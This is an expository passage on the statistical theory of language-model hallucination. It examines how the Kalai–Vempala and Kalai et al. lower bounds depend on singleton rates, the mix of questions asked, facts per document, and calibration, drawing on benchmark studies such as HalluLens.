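Here γ is the average chance of truth among the frontier statements that the model produces, weighted by how often it produces each one, and it must lie between α and β. If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model produces one hallucination for each discovery. If the chances run from 20% to 60%, the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between 1 to 4 and 3 to 2. A β close to 1 allows a higher ratio, but the statements it adds are already nearly certain, which Uzunoglu and colleagues compare to incremental science.

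They also bound the expected share of discoveries in a model's output. If the model is well calibrated and has plenty of training data, and calibration doesn't group frontier statements with observed ones, this share is at most β times the singleton rate and at least α × (1 − ρ) times the singleton rate. Here ρ, the frontier leakage, is the share of the model's new statements that are arbitrary. With α = 0.2, β = 0.6, ρ = 0.5 and a singleton rate of 0.20, the expected share is between 2% and 12%. As ρ approaches 1, the lower bound falls to zero, which is the case that Kalai and Vempala studied.

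The same reasoning lowers the floor on hallucination. Suppose a calibrated model gives 0.20 of its probability to unseen statements, matching a missing mass of 0.20. Under regularity, almost all of that is false, so the hallucination rate is about 0.20. If all of it goes to frontier statements with an even chance of being true, the rate is 0.10. In the earlier worked case, where a model was wrong 45% of the time, the missing facts would then account for at least 22% of the errors instead of 44%. If half of the new statements fall in the arbitrary group, a quarter of the guesses are right and the rate is 0.15. If nine guesses in ten are right, the rate is 0.02.

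The singleton rate would be about 0.20 in all of these cases. It counts every lunch that occurs once in the data, even if a habit makes that lunch predictable, so it overstates the lower bound wherever the facts have some pattern.

The 2025 bound is even more sensitive to partial knowledge. Suppose that, for the people who make up the missing mass of 0.20, the data show which half of the year each was born in, but not the day. A model that guesses a day is still wrong more than 99% of the time. But a classifier can now accept every date in the correct half of the year and reject the rest. It then accepts every true date and about half of the random false ones, so its error on these people falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The floor is twice the classifier's overall error, minus the small terms, so it falls from about 0.20 to about 0.10.

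A model can reach the lower figure by giving each of the 182 possible dates a probability just above 1/364 and declining to answer about half the time. Every reply it might give then has a probability above the threshold, so δ is close to zero. A model that always answers would be wrong nearly 20% of the time on the same data, and half of those errors would be in excess of the lower figure.

How much this matters in practice is unknown, because nobody has measured α and β for the facts that hallucination tests ask about. Uzunoglu and colleagues say the two constants are difficult to estimate. Kalai and Vempala note that regularity may fail for facts with a mild systematic component. For example, a surname can hint at a birthplace, and a job can hint at a degree. Such hints narrow the possible answers much more often than they determine the answer, so they are likely to lower the guaranteed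 minimum by more than they lower the error rate of a model that always guesses.

### Which falsehoods are plausible, and what counts as true

Kalai and Vempala leave the person applying the theorem to choose which statements to consider before counting the false ones. This should be a large set of arbitrary, plausible statements. For citations, they suggest leaving out details such as authors' middle names, because a reference with one wrong middle name is neither clearly factual nor clearly a hallucination.

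Padding the list of possible answers with falsehoods that the data already rule out doesn't raise the floor, because r rises by as much as the ratio falls. Asking for a full date of birth within a century, instead of a birthday, cuts the 2024 subtraction from 0.82 to 0.008. But if the data mention when each person left school, and so narrow the year of birth to a span of ten, the dates in that span are ten times as likely as the average date in the century. Then r is 10 and the subtraction rises to 0.08, the same as if only the 3,652 dates in the span were listed. The floor ultimately depends on how likely the best available guess is to be right.

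The list also determines how much of a model's output the floor covers. The singleton rate is a fraction of all training documents, including those without any listed fact. If one document in ten reports a lunch, and half of those lunches appear in no other document, the singleton rate is 0.05, so the floor for a calibrated model's whole output is about 5%.

In the 2024 framework, gibberish does not count as hallucination, because a document that contains no listed statement carries an "empty fact", which counts as true. Trigram models write mostly gibberish, so they have a low hallucination rate. The lower bound does not apply to them because they are calibrated only for single words and give the listed statements far less probability than those statements have in real text. Kalai and Vempala use this to explain why modern models hallucinate more than older ones trained with a similar objective.

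Kalai and colleagues also restrict their main theorem to plausible replies, but note that it still holds if one treats nonsense as a third category and counts it as error. Under that definition, a trigram model would have a very high error rate, so whether old models look better or worse than new ones depends on how one classifies nonsense.

The 2024 definition counts as true whatever the source of the training data could have produced. This definition is just as artificial, and Das and Srivastava stress that it is not truth in the ordinary sense. If the training text is a sample of Wikipedia, a model hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. It would therefore be hallucinating if it correctly stated a fact that Wikipedia omits, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's errors.

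Kalai and Vempala write that they chose this definition to keep the notation simple, and that the results would be the same if the world fixed the set of facts separately. Sparsity would then have to hold for all true statements, including the many that nobody writes down. It would hold for lunches, because each real lunch still has tens of thousands of false alternatives.

The choice of definition matters more when comparing the lower bound with a measured error rate, because testers check answers against the world. For birthdays the difference is negligible, since a guess about an unpublished birthday is right only one time in 365. In new research it can be large. If nobody had written down a chemical formula when the training text was collected, its probability in the source may be zero. A model that correctly predicts the formula has then hallucinated by the 2024 definition, even though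 a chemist who tested the compound would count the prediction as a discovery.

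## Whether the questions people ask resemble the training data

How often a model has to guess depends on what people ask it. The 2024 bound does not model prompts, and the 2025 bound assumes that each question is as common in use as in training. For example, if one training example in a million asks for a particular person's birthday, then one user question in a million must ask for it too. The 2025 bound also assumes that each training example pairs a question with a valid reply, although most of a real training corpus is ordinary text such as web pages and books.

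Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the questions people ask resemble the training data, and they expect higher error rates when the two differ. They don't prove this, and the error rate can also fall.

Only one step of the argument requires users' questions to resemble the training data. The classification theorem holds for any mix of questions, including the mix that users send. For a calibrated model, the lower bound is then roughly the share of users' questions whose answers the training data lack. The singleton rate estimates that share only if users ask about each fact as often as the training data mention it.

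### Popular and obscure facts

Suppose the training data lack 1% of the answers to questions about popular things and 50% of the answers to questions about obscure ones. If the model is calibrated on each type of question and the smaller subtracted terms are negligible, the lower bound on the hallucination rate is the average of 0.01 and 0.50, weighted by how often people ask each type.

| Source of the questions | Popular | Obscure | Floor |
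|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80% | 20% | 0.108 |
| Users | 98% | 2% | 0.020 |
| Benchmark | 10% | 90% | 0.451 |

The memorizing model described earlier has an error rate close to the floor in all three cases. It would be wrong on about 11% of questions in the training mix but only 2% of users' questions. The expectation of higher error rates is therefore wrong if users favor popular topics more than the training text does, but right if users or testers favor obscure ones.

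Using the wrong mix of questions distorts the share of errors that the floor accounts for. A tester who measures a 45% error rate on the benchmark and compares it with the training singleton rate of 10.8% would attribute 24% of the errors to missing facts, although missing facts force nearly all of them. A tester who measures a 2% error rate among users would be far below the supposed floor and might conclude that the theorem is wrong.

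The version of the 2024 bound that covers several types of fact can supply the inputs for reweighting. Its singleton rates are shares of all training documents, so the obscure type in this example has a rate of 0.10. Dividing by the 20% of documents that concern obscure things gives the 50% rate within that type, which is the rate reweighting needs.

A model that is calibrated on the training mix may also be miscalibrated on another mix. Since δ compares totals, differences in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that replies the model rates above the threshold are 5 percentage points more common in its output than in the training distribution for popular questions, and 20 points less common for obscure ones. In the 80/20 mix, these differences contribute +4 and −4 points, so δ is zero. In the 10/90 mix, they total −17.5 points, so δ is 0.175 and the floor falls from 0.451 to 0.276.

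### Prompts that contain the facts

Kalai and Vempala note in an appendix that prompts can increase hallucination or make it unnecessary. If every prompt is a complete document, a model can avoid errors by adding nothing. More generally, a model doesn't need to guess when the prompt, rather than the reply, contains the facts. They also see no clear statistical reason for errors in summaries or translations, because one can check the output against the source text and discard whatever doesn't match.

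Measured rates fit this. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hallucination tests, cites a leaderboard on which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had a hallucination rate of 1.5% when summarising texts. It gave wrong answers to about 43% of *HalluLens*'s short questions about Wikipedia pages. The two tests grade errors differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

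An unfamiliar question can also cause errors when no fact is missing. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" in their 2025 preprint. They suggest that this question may be unlikely in the training data and may lead some models to a wrong answer. The answer follows from the wording, so the singleton rate does not affect how often models get it wrong.

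### How testers choose questions

The theorem weights each question by how often it occurs in the training distribution, whereas a benchmark usually counts every question once. In the earlier example of ten documents about five people, the missing mass was about 30%. But if those five people live in a town of 100 and a tester asks for each resident's birthday, the training data lack 95% of the answers.

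SimpleQA is also a list of separate questions. Kalai and colleagues quote one about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Many texts mention Santa Anna, who was president of Mexico several times, but far fewer give those years. A lower bound for the question would depend on how often the training data omit such details, and they may omit them much more often than they omit famous people.

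Selecting hard questions changes the mix further. Suppose a tester starts with questions in the 80/20 training mix and keeps only those that an older model, trained on the same data, gets wrong. If the older model fails on every missing fact and on 10% of the others, missing facts rise from 10.8% of the questions to 55%. A new calibrated model trained on the same data would have a floor of about 0.55 on this test. Questions that the older model got wrong even though the answers were in its training data also rise, from 9% to 45%, so the filter increases the likely excess as well as the floor.

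Bang and colleagues instead tried to ask only about facts in the training data. They selected 5,000 of 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages and had a language model write a short question about a random section of each. They assume that developers trained the tested models on Wikipedia. If so, the training data contain every answer, even if many occur only once, so the test's floor is close to zero and GPT-4o's 43% is almost entirely excess. Errors in the reference answers can explain only a little of that excess, since 97.2% of the answers in a checked sample were correct.

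### Error rates and popularity

To vary the difficulty, Bang and colleagues sorted the pages into ten groups by harmonic centrality, which is higher when fewer links separate a page from the rest, and took 500 pages from each group. They used harmonic centrality as a rough proxy for how often a page's content appears in training data. It is rough because a well-connected page can contain details that few other texts repeat. One of their questions is who played the flute on "Living in the Material World".

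They tested 13 models, all from 2024. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet tended to hallucinate more on the least central pages, as the reweighting example would suggest. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 27% of the questions it attempted wrong, and this rate was roughly constant across the groups. It declined fewer questions on the better-known pages and gave more correct answers there, but its wrong answers must also have made up a larger share of all questions on those pages.

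If the model attempted 30% of the hardest questions and 60% of the easiest, and got 27% of its attempts wrong in each group, it would be wrong on 8% of the hardest questions and 16% of the easiest. The lower bound for a calibrated model, however, is higher on the hardest questions. Popularity therefore predicts the error rate per question only if the model declines about equally often at every level of popularity.

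Language models seem to make fewer errors on questions that resemble ordinary use than on benchmarks of obscure facts. In the tests described earlier, GPT-5.2 without web browsing made errors on a much smaller share of prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations than leading 2025 models did on SimpleQA questions. The models and the definitions of an error differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the questions. Estimating the lower bound on a deployed assistant's error rate would require sorting its users' questions by whether the training data contain the answers.

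### Questions with no true answer

In the 2025 theorem, every question has exactly one correct answer besides abstaining. A question about something that doesn't exist has no such answer, but pointing out the mistake is still a valid reply. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make a similar point about the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Neither "yes" nor "no" is an acceptable answer to whether it is true, but a model can reply that the axioms don't settle it.

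Questions about invented things add nothing to the missing mass, because there is no true fact for the training data to lack. The lower bound for these questions is therefore zero, and it explains none of the invented answers. Bang and colleagues tested how often models accept invented things as real. They made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by recombining words from real names, and had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products. They checked the first set against databases and the second with a search engine, then asked the models to describe each item. The table gives the share of items that each of five models, out of the 13 tested, treated as real.

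| Model | Species and medicines | Businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% |

All 13 models accepted invented species and medicines more often than invented businesses, events and products. The training data contain no facts about any of these items, so a lack of facts can't explain the difference between the two groups or between the models. The recombined names may look more familiar. A Claude model described one invented species, *Koponeniella brandegeei*, as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was all it could confidently provide.

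A false premise can have the same effect on a base model. Kalai and Vempala give the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". The model is unlikely to continue this text by admitting ignorance, because such retractions are rare in the training text. Their calibration condition doesn't restrict how a model continues a particular prompt, so if people sent only prompts like this one, the hallucination rate could be extremely high regardless of the singleton rate.

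### Facts that change after training

The 2024 bound assumes that the world doesn't change. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. When asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo, although Paris hosted the Games in 2024. They don't count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. The answer would also be true under the 2024 definition. But a tester who checks it against the world will count it as an error.

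The singleton rate doesn't capture these errors. Facts about the Tokyo Games appear many times in the training data, so they are not singletons. A calibrated model will repeat the old answer with high probability, and more repetition in the training data would make that more likely.

In the reweighting example, the floor on the error rate for users' questions was 0.020. Suppose 5% of those questions concern something that has changed since training, and the model always gives the old answer. If its error rate on the rest equals the floor, it would be wrong on 0.95 × 0.020 + 0.05 = 6.9% of all questions. Fewer than a third of those errors would come from facts that the training distribution contained but the training data missed.

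### Copies in the training data

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contain duplicates and are not independent draws. The Good-Turing estimate requires independent draws because it relies on repetition to indicate that a fact is common. If a crawler saves every web page twice, no fact occurs exactly once, so the singleton rate is zero even though the missing mass hasn't changed.

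Removing duplicates has the opposite effect. Suppose the three documents that give Ben's birthday in the earlier example are copies of one text. Deleting two of them leaves eight documents, four of which give a birthday that appears only once, so the singleton rate rises from 30% to 50%. The training data still contain the same five birthdays. A corpus that mentioned every birthday in the world exactly once would have a singleton rate of 100%, yet a program that memorised it could answer every question about birthdays.

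Developers put a lot of effort into removing duplicates, as Kalai and Vempala mention when they discuss whether any facts occur only once in a corpus that might cover the entire web. They add that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once even as the data set grows. But the singleton rate is the number of these entities divided by the number of documents, not by the number of entities. If half of 1,000 people appear once in 10,000 documents, the rate is 5%. If half of 5,000 people appear once in 100,000 documents, it is 2.5%. So the lower bound on hallucination can fall as the corpus grows, even if the fraction of entities that appear once stays constant.

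### Errors on infinitely many questions

Some proofs that hallucination is inevitable make no assumption about the questions people ask. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory of computation to show that any computable language model will hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which a single set of correct answers makes every possible program err on infinitely many inputs. Their diagonal argument numbers all programs, then defines the correct answers to disagree with each program on infinitely many inputs.

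Suzuki and colleagues argue that hallucination on infinitely many inputs has little practical importance, because those inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users see an error only about once in a million questions. The paper notes that information theorists often treat errors on such improbable sets as negligible. It proves that suitable training can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data and prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. It concludes that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

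This is compatible with the missing-mass bound, which concerns how often errors occur, not whether they occur at all. Kalai and Vempala write that the rate is what matters, because a model that gives every string some probability will sometimes hallucinate, but will do so rarely if that probability is small.

Missing mass shrinks as data accumulate, but it can still be large with the data a developer has. If a billion facts are equally common, a billion documents with one fact each leave about 37% of the facts unseen, three billion leave 5%, and ten billion leave less than 0.01%. If some facts are much rarer than others, covering the last few percentage points takes far more documents.

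The 2024 bound holds when the training data and the real world follow exactly the same distribution, and it comes from the limited size of the sample. Suzuki and colleagues set it aside, mistakenly describing it as a result about training data that differ from the real world.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that such reassuring results assume the training data adequately represent the environment in which people use the model. In an open world, it argues, "no finite past can guarantee correctness in an infinite future". That rules out a guarantee of zero errors, but a model could still have a very low error rate if only one question in a thousand involved something new.

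## Documents and answers that contain many facts

The bounds allow at most one fact per document or answer, so they don't model an obituary that gives a person's birthday, birthplace, career and surviving relatives, or a biography in which a chatbot states thirty facts.

To keep the notation simple, Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact. The probability of a fact is then the total probability of the documents that state it. They write that sets of facts could replace single facts with more notation, and that the simple setting is enough to show that calibrated models hallucinate. They also write that a model might be less likely to hallucinate if documents contain several facts, but they don't explain why.

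### How surrounding facts change the minimum

Facts in the same text may narrow each other down. Suppose a notice says that a woman died on 3 March 2019, aged 80. Without the notice, her date of birth could be any of about 36,500 days in a century. With it, only about 365 days remain. The amount subtracted in the 2024 bound then rises from 0.008 to about 0.82, so a singleton rate of 0.20 no longer guarantees any errors. But a model that guessed one of the remaining dates would still be wrong 364 times in 365. If the notice adds that she died on her birthday, only one date is left and the model doesn't need to guess.

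One fact can also imply another. Kalai and Vempala point out that a sentence about a woman's lunch at a particular restaurant implies that she has eaten there. A model can state the implied fact correctly even if no training document does, so some of the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to true ones.

Differences in wording can have the opposite effect. The 2024 framework treats all documents that express the same fact as equivalent, but the 2025 theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect even more hallucinations when a fact has several wordings, though they don't prove it. Suppose the ten documents about five birthdays in the earlier example all use different wording. A program that recognised only exact matches would find ten sentences that each occur once, and the singleton rate would be 100% instead of 30%. A good language model recognises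 many paraphrases as the same fact, so its effective rate should be much closer to 30%.

### Counting the facts in an obituary

Kalai and colleagues note that a person's birthday might appear only once, in an obituary. Suppose 50 training documents mention Chloe, a retired teacher, and one of them is her obituary. All 50 name the school where she taught, ten give the year she retired, and four give the date she died. Only the obituary gives her birthday, her birthplace and her daughter's name. In total, these six facts appear 67 times.

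| Unit | Items that occur once | Total occurrences | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Facts of any type | 3 | 67 | 4.5% |
| Birthdays | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Schools | 0 | 50 | 0% |

Chloe is mentioned more than once, but half of the facts about her occur only once. The 2025 theorem counts questions, so "When is Chloe's birthday?" is a singleton because her birthday is stated only once, however many documents mention her. A lower bound for birthday questions therefore requires a count of how often each birthday appears, and the number of times a person is mentioned is a poor substitute.

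The denominator of the singleton rate should be the number of stated facts, which equals the number of documents if each document states exactly one fact. Dividing Chloe's three singletons by her 50 documents gives 6% instead of 4.5%. If every document were an obituary with three facts that no other text contained, dividing by the number of documents would give a singleton rate of 300%, which can't estimate a probability.

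Counting repeated mentions within a document causes a different error. If the obituary gives Chloe's birthday in its heading and again in the text, the birthday occurs twice but in only one document. The Good-Turing estimate should use the number of documents that state each fact.

Splitting the obituary into six question-and-answer pairs would make it fit the 2025 format, but the pairs would not be independent draws, because they always appear together. If a corpus yielded a million pairs from 100,000 obituaries, a cautious calculation would use 100,000 as the sample size. In the earlier birthday example, a sample of that size was too small to guarantee any floor.

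Kalai and Vempala's version for several types of fact avoids part of the problem by extracting facts of each type separately, so a document may contain one birthday, one birthplace and one school. With six types, the third term of the 2024 bound grows from 300 to 1,800 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, and the sampling term grows from 6.2/√n to 7.0/√n. A football club's page with the birthdays of 25 players would still break the assumption that a document contains at most one fact of each type. The bound also weakens, as it did for the death notice, if the birthplaces give any hint about the birthdays.

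### Errors per claim and per answer

A long answer has many chances to contain an error. If a model makes errors independently at a rate e per claim, an answer with m claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^m. The table uses e = 2%.

| Claims in the answer | Answers with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 100 | 87% |

Kalai and colleagues suggest that a request such as "Write a biography about..." can fit their framework if any response with one or more falsehoods counts as an error. They add that it would be natural to grade hallucination by the number of errors instead.

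Suppose the floor is 1.5% per claim and a model gets 2% of its claims wrong. The floor then accounts for 75% of the model's errors. But if a tester reports that 45% of the model's 30-claim answers contain an error and compares this figure with the same 1.5%, the floor seems to account for only about 3%, even though the model and its errors are the same.

The tester could convert the floor to the same unit, the share of answers with an error. If the errors forced by missing facts are independent, they affect 1 − 0.985^30, or 36%, of answers, which is 80% of the observed rate. But the theorem doesn't show that they are independent. With 30 claims per answer and 2% of claims wrong, the share of answers with an error could range from 2%, if the errors all fell in the same few answers, to 60%, if no answer had more than one. Likewise, a floor of 1.5% per claim guarantees errors in only 1.5% of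 answers.

### Runs of errors and the length of the answer

Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested whether getting one fact right or wrong predicts getting the next one right. They asked 16 small open models 3,000 questions about 600 Wikipedia topics, once separately and once in groups of five. In the groups, accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth. Models answered the next question correctly 57% of the time after four correct answers in a row and 24% of the time after three wrong answers.

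Differences between topics would produce runs like these, which Islam and colleagues take as evidence that errors cascade. Half of their topics came from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the least viewed. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, with independent errors within each topic. After four correct answers, the topic is probably easy, and the chance that the fifth answer is correct is 60%. After three wrong answers, the chance that the next is correct is 24%. These figures are very close to the measured ones, although no error in this example causes another.

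The decline from the first question to the fifth could also have another cause: the language model that wrote the questions may have tended to start with the best-known fact. Still, almost all of the models did better when they answered the same questions one at a time. If a model answers a question correctly when it is asked alone but incorrectly in a group, a gap in its training data probably didn't cause the error, so most of these extra errors belong to the excess.

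In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found much weaker links between errors. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia and Google Search. The correlation between errors in consecutive claims was only about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims further apart. The calculation subtracts each biography's own error rate, so differences between famous and obscure people don't inflate the correlation.

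They also introduced an error into the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue from there. In the rest of the biography, 91.2% of claims were correct, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was left unchanged. This is good evidence that a wrong detail need not make later claims less accurate. It is weaker evidence about errors in general, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth.

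Longer biographies were nevertheless less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked for 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% when they asked for 500. Accuracy depended on how much the model had to write about one subject. In one comparison, 86.0% of claims were correct when it wrote 400 words on each of two subjects in separate replies, and 88.3% when it wrote 200 words on each in a single reply. The amount of preceding text didn't seem to matter, since a 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% correct whether it followed 100 or 400 words on the person's early life. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses up the facts it knows well and turns to less certain ones.

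If they are right, the lower bound on the error rate per claim probably rises with the length of the answer, because a longer biography requires rarer facts. Their experiment can't show how many of the added errors concern facts missing from the training data and how many concern facts the model learned poorly. The error rates are also uncertain because their automatic checker agreed with human judges on only 89% of claims, though comparisons between settings should be more reliable.

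At these rates, counting the answers that contain errors is almost useless. The biographies each contained about 60 claims after the first sentence, and about 9% of those claims were wrong. If the errors were independent, 99.7% of the biographies would contain at least one error.

### When one false claim leads to others

Some claims depend on earlier ones. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that was asked about "BVI noise", a helicopter acoustics term. The system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then gave a wrong explanation consistent with that mistake. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) looks for similar chains in the work of AI agents that search for sources and write reports. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors linked to later errors occurred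 in the first third of the work. An automatic comparison of claims identified these links, so some may not be causal.

Experiments that edit a model's answer give better evidence of cause. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 answers in which a wrong fact was followed by further claims, replaced the first wrong fact and had the models rewrite the rest. Inserting the correct fact cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well.

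A common explanation of such chains is that the model knows the truth but keeps its text consistent with an early slip. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. They found that models defend a wrong answer with claims they reject when asked separately. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, however, the models answered the separate question correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases. The first error usually came from missing knowledge, although the experiment doesn't show whether the training data lacked the fact or the model failed to learn it.

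Errors can also lead to more errors when the model isn't missing any facts. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on long tasks with a single correct output. When 15% of a model's earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later items were correct. This may be partly because the scoring compares items by position, so one skipped item can make many later ones count as wrong.

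To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues used a task in which the model converts a DNA sequence by a fixed rule, with A becoming T and C becoming G. They changed earlier letters in the model's answer and had it write the next one. Adding errors made the next letter less likely to be correct, and fixing errors had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Accuracy also fell as the answer got longer, but 95% of that effect had appeared after about 67 letters. Each correct letter depends only on the matching letter in the input, so the earlier mistakes gave the model no logical reason to err. Because the task follows a fixed rule, the lower bound on its error rate is zero, and all of these errors are above the bound. Factual writing may behave differently, as the results for biographies suggest.

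When one error leads to others, the error rate per claim and the share of answers with an error change differently. If a model gets 2% of its claims wrong but its errors come in groups of three, only about 18% of its 30-claim answers contain an error, compared with 45% if the errors are independent. The floor's apparent share of the errors also depends on which measure is used. Suppose missing facts force 1.5% of claims to be wrong, and each of these errors leads to one more false claim in the same answer. The error rate per claim is then 3%, and the floor accounts for half of it. The share of answers with an error is still 36%, and none of those answers would contain an error if the model had known the missing facts.

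## Whether deployed models are calibrated, and why they guess

The last of the five premises is calibration. Base models are likely to be calibrated because of how developers train them. But people mostly use assistants, and the post-training that produces them often makes a model less calibrated and changes how readily it guesses.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining lowers a quantity called the loss. For each text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text, so it is low when the model finds real text likely. Kalai and colleagues connect the loss to δ, the calibration term in their bound, through a small adjustment to the model. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply above the threshold by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The slope of the loss at s = 1, where the adjustment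 changes nothing, is

share of the model's output above the threshold − share of the training distribution above the threshold

and δ is the size of this slope. With prompts, the rescaling happens separately for each prompt, with the same s throughout, and the result is the same.

Suppose the replies that a model rates above the threshold make up 70% of its output but only 60% of the training distribution, so δ is 0.10. Setting s to 0.64 lowers their share of the output to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.02 per text. A model at a minimum of the loss can't be improved this way, so its δ is zero. But the possible improvement shrinks with δ, and closing a gap of one percentage point would reduce the loss by only about 0.0002.

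The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. It also concerns the loss on fresh text from the training distribution, which can differ from the loss on the training data. Suppose a model has memorised every birthday in its training data, the missing mass is 20%, and the model gives one confident date for everybody else. On the training data, δ is zero, because all of the answers and all of the model's output are above the threshold. On fresh text, δ is about 0.20. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point, which would explain why some classifiers are severely overconfident.

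A small δ is still a weak guarantee because it measures calibration at only one threshold. The model in an earlier example had a δ close to zero even though it had forgotten a quarter of the birthdays in its training data.

δ is easy to estimate in principle. An auditor would take a sample of training texts and a sample of the model's own texts, and compare the shares above the threshold. With 10,000 texts in each sample, the standard error would be at most 0.7 percentage points. But the auditor would need access to the training data and to the model's probabilities, and would have to count the plausible wrong answers to set the threshold. Kalai and Vempala concede that the many possible wordings of a fact may make their own version of calibration intractable to measure, and suggest testing it on synthetic data in which each fact has one standard form.

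### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, and both papers on the lower bounds reprint it. The base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test, but much less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good replies. Kalai and Vempala caution that this is a different kind of calibration from theirs. The model only had to choose between four letters, so the results don't show how often it would state an invented birthday. GPT-4 is also now more than three years old.

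Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration over the meanings of free-form answers. They asked a model each question 50 times and used another language model to group answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among the questions where its confidence is 70%, the most common answer is correct 70% of the time. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems, a set of trivia questions and SimpleQA.

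Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were not, and they were usually overconfident. To see which part of post-training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version was well calibrated. A version further trained to predict the text of example conversations, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, was roughly calibrated. A version also trained on pairs of better and worse replies, using direct preference optimization, was significantly miscalibrated.

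Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the slope argument. They prove that a model is calibrated on its most common answers exactly when no adjustment of a certain type would reduce the loss. One such adjustment is to lower the probability of the most common answer whenever the model's confidence is 70%. Since a language model writes one token at a time, it can easily make that adjustment only if it can predict how likely it is to end up at each answer. They proved only part of this explanation, but they tested it on maths problems by training small add-ons to predict a model's spread of answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

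The explanation implies that calibration should fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were indeed underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the model's 50 answers to each problem.

These results support the premise for base models, but they don't measure δ, because δ covers every answer above a threshold and includes abstentions, while Nakkiran and colleagues looked only at the most common answer. They also found no link between a base model's accuracy and its calibration, which fits the earlier point that a calibrated model can have a very large excess.

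Other evidence also suggests that current models are overconfident. *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (Gruber, Walha and colleagues, 2026) used numerical representations of what answers mean and found that current models were systematically overconfident. Kalai and colleagues report that most models had calibration errors, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. They add that calibration error is a poor guide to hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error.

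### What miscalibration does to the floor

The bound subtracts δ from the singleton rate, so when both are 0.20 it gives no guarantee. This can happen whether a model is cautious or reckless. Suppose every birthday question in the training data has a date as its answer, a model remembers all the birthdays it saw, and the missing mass is 0.20. The table gives the results for four ways of handling the people whose birthdays the model did not see, leaving out the small terms in the bound.

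| Reply when the birthday is missing | Error rate | δ | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses spread evenly over the calendar | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" for half of the people, evenly spread guesses for the rest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "I don't know" for everyone | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One confident date for each person | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last two models have the same δ because each puts all its probability on a reply that the training distribution doesn't contain, but one is never wrong and the other is wrong on a fifth of all questions. A model can therefore lose calibration without making fewer errors. The overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found after post-training looks more like the last row than the third.

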